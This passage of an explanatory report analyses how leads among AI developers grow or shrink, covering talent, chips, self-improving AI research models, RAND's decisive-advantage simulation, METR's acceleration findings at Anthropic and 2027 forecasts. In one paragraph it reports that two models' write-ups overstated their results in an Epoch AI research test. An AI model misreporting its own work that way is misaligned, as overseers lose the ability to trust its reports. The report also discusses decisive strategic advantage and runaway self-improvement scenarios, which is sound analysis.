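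If algorithms matter most, a leader's advantage depends on how fast they spread. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same capability needs a sixth of the computing power a year later. A developer with a constant supply of training compute, a tenth the size of the leader's, would need about 15 months of progress at that rate to reach the leader's present level. backslashN worries that international agreements that limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips would work less well if models near the frontier needed only modest ones.

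Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers use it to find better algorithms. This agrees with Epoch's finding that experiments take more computing power than final training runs. Richer laboratories can therefore use their money to develop better methods, though these may leak to competitors in a way that data centres cannot. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the allocation of computing power as one of its three subjects, which may give outsiders a clearer view of the balance.

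Kaplan's post also provides a new way to compare the leaders. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's trend. Loss does not depend on benchmarks, so it avoids one of Lewis's objections to capability scores. But it does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since o1.

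### Researchers leave as well as join

A leading laboratory can offer researchers interesting work, plenty of chips and valuable shares, but rivals also look there first when they want to hire. Contrary Research counts 14 other researchers who eventually followed Dario Amodei from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI had an early lead in large models, and its former staff founded Anthropic, which now has the top model on most indexes.

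Later departures have created weaker rivals. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025. In July 2026 its Inkling-Small model scored 150.2 on the ECI, matching GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier. Skilled people evidently take enough knowledge with them to build a competitive model within a year and a half, but a new company without a large supply of chips still lags behind the leaders.

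Hiring helps most when a company already has the other resources it needs. xAI and Meta both had huge budgets but spent them differently.

### xAI bought chips, and Meta bought people

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals. In August 2024 it opened Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that began with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Meta had been close to the frontier in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama 4 was a failure. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI laboratory. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

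The table uses Epoch AI's September data. The last column is the backward-looking gap.

| Company and model | Release | ECI | Points behind the leader | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 5.6 | 113 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 | 84 |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 188 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 33 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 11.6 | 206 |
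| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6.0 | 141 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 181 |

xAI came within a point of first place little more than two years after its founding, so an outsider with enough money could reach the frontier. It could not stay there. By August 2026, Grok was about six months behind. The company had lost people in the meantime, and half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026.

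Meta's hiring seems to have partly worked. Its deficit fell from nearly 12 points with Llama 4 to 6 a year later, although the time between releases and Meta's heavy spending on data centres may also have helped. By August the deficit had grown again, to 7 points.

Meta and xAI therefore ended up about six months behind the leader by different routes. Moonshot had far fewer chips than either, yet its Kimi K3 scored higher than both in July. In early September, Artificial Analysis instead ranked Meta third and xAI fourth, ahead of Moonshot. On either measure, their spending put them among the close followers, but neither has held first place.

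Meta has since lost third place to Google and now competes partly on price. In November, Artificial Analysis found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta offered models that no rival beat on both score and cost. Meta's Muse Ember matched Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. It now rents out capacity at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2, to customers including Anthropic.

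## Automated AI research: whether the next jump feeds on itself

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept overtaking one another partly because all three have improved their models at similar speeds. That could end if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Each new model would be a better researcher than the last, so the laboratory with the best model would also build the next one fastest, and a rival could fall behind even if it matched that laboratory's spending.

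The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that whoever holds it can stop anyone else from catching up. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to *superintelligence*, far beyond human ability in every field, during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

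A short lag might matter a great deal in this scenario. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calculate that the scenario fits about six years of progress, at recent rates, into eight months. At that pace, a rival two months behind would trail by a year and a half of ordinary progress.

### How quickly improvements get harder to find

A loop of this kind can also slow down, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates both possibilities. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need 3 months for the 6 papers and four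 researchers need 4.5 months for the 18, so progress slows. If those doublings take only 3 papers and then 4.5, they need 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up.

Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last. Forethought expresses this with a number called *r*, the returns to software research: how many times AI software doubles in capability each time the total research ever done on it doubles. In the simplest version of the model,

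time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so after a one-month doubling the next three would take 19, 12 and under 8 days. Forethought calls that case a *software intelligence explosion*, because it needs no additional chips.

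Nobody can measure *r* for AI researchers yet, but Epoch AI has estimated it for human researchers by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
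| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even that evidence does not rule out the feedback loop dying out. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers, which ignores any change in their skill.

Davidson and Houlden adjusted such estimates for limited computing power and for AI systems growing smarter as well as cheaper. They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. They also assumed that the first AI that could replace every human researcher at a laboratory would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They lowered *r* a little with each doubling until it reached zero at an ultimate limit.

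With chips held constant, they roughly estimated a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. They also estimated a roughly 20% chance that progress would be faster than in *AI 2027*.

Much of the 60% comes from the initial speed-up rather than from the feedback. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so speeding up software progress eightfold would produce four years of ordinary AI progress in one year even if *r* were exactly 1. They call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation", and the initial speed-up is one of its most uncertain inputs.

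### What a constant lag does to a lead

Forethought's models follow a single developer. The following illustration adds a second one that obeys the same growth law but starts three months later. Let *A* be the amount of research a developer's AI systems can do, starting at 1, with time *t* in years. Suppose first that growth accelerates, so that *A* grows at a speed of *A*^1.5. The leader is then at

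*A* = 1 / (1 − *t*/2)²

After three months, the leader is at 1.3 and the follower is just starting at 1. After 1.8 years, the leader is at 100 and the follower at 20. The follower is three months behind throughout, but the leader's advantage grows from 1.3 times to 5 times. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's for this law and three others.

| Speed of growth | Value of *r* | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 1.8 years |
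|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*^0.5 (slowing) | 0.67 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| *A* (steady) | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| *A*^1.17 (Forethought's median) | 1.2 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| *A*^1.5 (fast acceleration) | 2 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 5.06 |

When growth slows, the ratio keeps falling towards 1, reaching 1.04 after ten years. At Forethought's median value of *r*, the ratio hardly rises in two years. Accelerating progress alone therefore puts a leader out of reach only if *r* is well above 1 or the acceleration lasts a long time. The starting speed matters too. If growth were steady but four times as fast, a three-month lag would mean a ratio of 2.7 from the beginning.

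Real developers do not follow identical laws. The next table takes the case of fast acceleration and changes the follower's circumstances.

| What changes | Leader's advantage after 1.8 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 times |
| Spillovers cut the lag to six weeks | 2.6 times |
| The leader withholds its models, and the lag grows to six months | 12 times |
| The follower's research is a fifth slower | 14 times |
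| The follower's research is a fifth slower, but spillovers let it start only six weeks behind | 11 times |

Knowledge that spills over to rivals helps a close follower a lot. A leader can reduce these spillovers by keeping a model to itself, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos Preview, so that only its own staff can do research with the better model.

A persistent difference in speed matters even more, because it compounds. A follower whose research is a fifth slower is three months behind at the start and more than eight months behind when it reaches the leader's level of 100. Computing power is the most likely source of such a difference. Chips now run a laboratory's experiments, but if AI systems did the research, chips would run the researchers too. A laboratory with ten times as many chips could then have ten times as many researchers and run ten times as many experiments, though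 some of the researchers would duplicate each other's work.

### RAND's model of a lead that compounds

A leader might also pull away without AI that improves itself. The research institute RAND examined how in a model of two rival blocs, published in February 2026. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines its title as a state of competition in which gaps widen over time and make it ever harder for the follower to challenge the leader. The follower need not be far behind when this starts. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the report's author describes three feedback loops:

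- In an *intelligence explosion*, better AI speeds up the development of AI.
- In a *development flywheel*, wide use of AI produces data that improves it, which leads to wider use.
- In a *hardware moat*, income from AI pays for more chips and data centres, which improve the models and earn more income.

Technology spreads to rivals, and any economy takes time to build more capital. Both work against these loops and shrink an early lead if they are stronger, but if the loops are stronger, even a modest lead grows without limit.

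The steady-gap formula for followers helps show why there is a threshold. In that example, the leader gained 14 points a year and the follower gained 6, plus one more for every point of the gap, so the gap settled at 8 points. If the lead also adds half a point a year to the leader's gains for every point of the gap, the gap settles at 16 points. If it adds 0.9 points, the gap settles at 80. If it adds 1 point or more, the gap keeps growing, because the leader gains at least as much from being ahead as the follower gains from having someone to copy.

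By the same arithmetic, a follower should act early. Suppose each point of the gap adds 1.5 points a year to the leader's progress. After subtracting what the follower learns, the leader pulls away by 8 points a year plus half the current gap. A measure that slows the leader by 10 points a year will shrink a gap of 2 points, because the leader would otherwise pull away by only 9 points a year. The same measure won't shrink a gap of 10 points, because the leader would otherwise pull away by 13.

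RAND simulated 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60% of runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's while the gap was still growing. Of those runs, 96% involved AI that improved itself. Only 82 runs reached that gap without it, nearly all through the hardware moat. Development flywheels were almost never enough, which is consistent with the weakness of the public evidence that more users produce a better model. The median time to the 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it, though some runs with self-improving AI took three years.

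The author also tested two responses by the follower, which begin only once the follower can see the gap. One, called "full stack denial", slows the leader's research and restricts its ability to build capacity. Applied when the leader already had five times the follower's income, it prevented a decisive outcome in over 90% of runs without self-improving AI but in only 12% of runs with it. The other limits the spread of the leader's technology and weakens its flywheel. For both, a weak early response worked better than a strong late one.

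The 40 to 60% is a share of the assumptions tested, not an estimate of how likely such an outcome is. The model leaves out allies, other countries and military power. It tracks income, so it could show one bloc dominating economically even if both had equally good AI models. Its timescale also differs from that of *AI 2027*, where the decisive part takes about a year.

### What the laboratories and their testers found in late 2026

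AI already does much of the work of improving AI, but people disagree about what that means. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who think full automation is on its way and others who see one more set of software tools.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reported that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

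By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was describing AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released more models since the October finding, so its position may have changed. But that finding deserves more weight because it came from a structured safety assessment, while Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about a successful run of products.

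Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique.

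The test covers one technique and is demanding, since the models had to find a worthwhile idea and carry out the whole project. A model that fails it could still save a human researcher a great deal of time on coding and experiments.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks up to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

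The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Unreleased models contribute to this result, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

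METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, part of its advantage is knowledge a rival could use immediately, and its lead depends on keeping that knowledge secret.

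Another possible cause of the faster progress is the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

METR's broader tests of public models, published on November 20, support that distinction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks require the kind of judgement needed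 to choose a research direction.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The 27-hour estimate might therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

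### Do experiments set the limit?

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point out that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Training a new model also takes months, no matter how quickly its designers think.

Forethought replies that better software makes experiments and training runs cheaper, so both could speed up along with everything else. Davidson and Houlden build the limit into their model by multiplying the two inputs together:

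research = (researchers' labour)^α × (computing power for experiments)^(1 − α)

If α is one half, a hundred times more labour produces ten times more research. A fixed supply of chips then slows progress, but enough extra labour can always make up for it. A strict sceptic would reject the formula and argue that every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs, so a hundred times more labour without more chips would produce no more research.

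Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses METR's estimate for a rough check in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the increase in labour it would require. Chips contribute part of the progress and are not arriving twice as fast, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour input must be four to nine times as large, the square of that increase. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

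Anthropic's staff informally report gains of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate. But in the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would require a gain of about fortyfold. If that estimate was right, a twelvefold gain could not explain what METR measured. Either experiments limit progress less than Anthropic thought, or something other than AI's labour has contributed more than METR believes.

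In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from the report that AI is closer to automating research than he had realised, but he treats whether progress would then keep accelerating as a separate question. He argues that a doubling achieved mostly through more labour rules out the strongest claims about a bottleneck, but that a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also be discoverable only with larger training runs, which a laboratory with fixed chips could not carry out. METR saw nothing likely to stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

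If experiments limit progress, growth is more likely to slow, and the gap between developers with similar numbers of chips will shrink. But a developer with far fewer chips would stay behind, however good its researchers. Jared Kaplan's view that compute may be the most important resource for AI research implies the same. If experiments matter less, a follower with good researchers but few chips has a better chance of catching up, and secrecy becomes more valuable to the leader.

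### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, about the result of crediting AI with four fifths of the rise from 1 to 1.9. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

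| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

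These methods all use data from Anthropic or METR's reading of it, so one mistake in the data or the reading would move several dates together. Only the full model allows for AI speeding up research further, and it gives the earliest date. When the group also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. The group warns that it wrote the update quickly and may have made errors.

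Their forecasts have also changed a great deal. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before November, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now think has happened below 4%. They put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, although general progress had been behind it.

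None of this has yet separated one American laboratory from the others. METR found a speed-up of 1.4 times when it included all developers' models, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's alone. Anthropic may be pulling away, but METR offers two more mundane explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. OpenAI's quick response to Claude Fable 5.2 in November also suggests that the leading laboratories are speeding up together.

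A lagging developer could narrow the gap faster by theft than by research. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe of a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the model would erase most of the leader's head start in a day. But a thief with fewer chips than the leader would run fewer AI researchers and slower experiments, so the gap would start to widen again.
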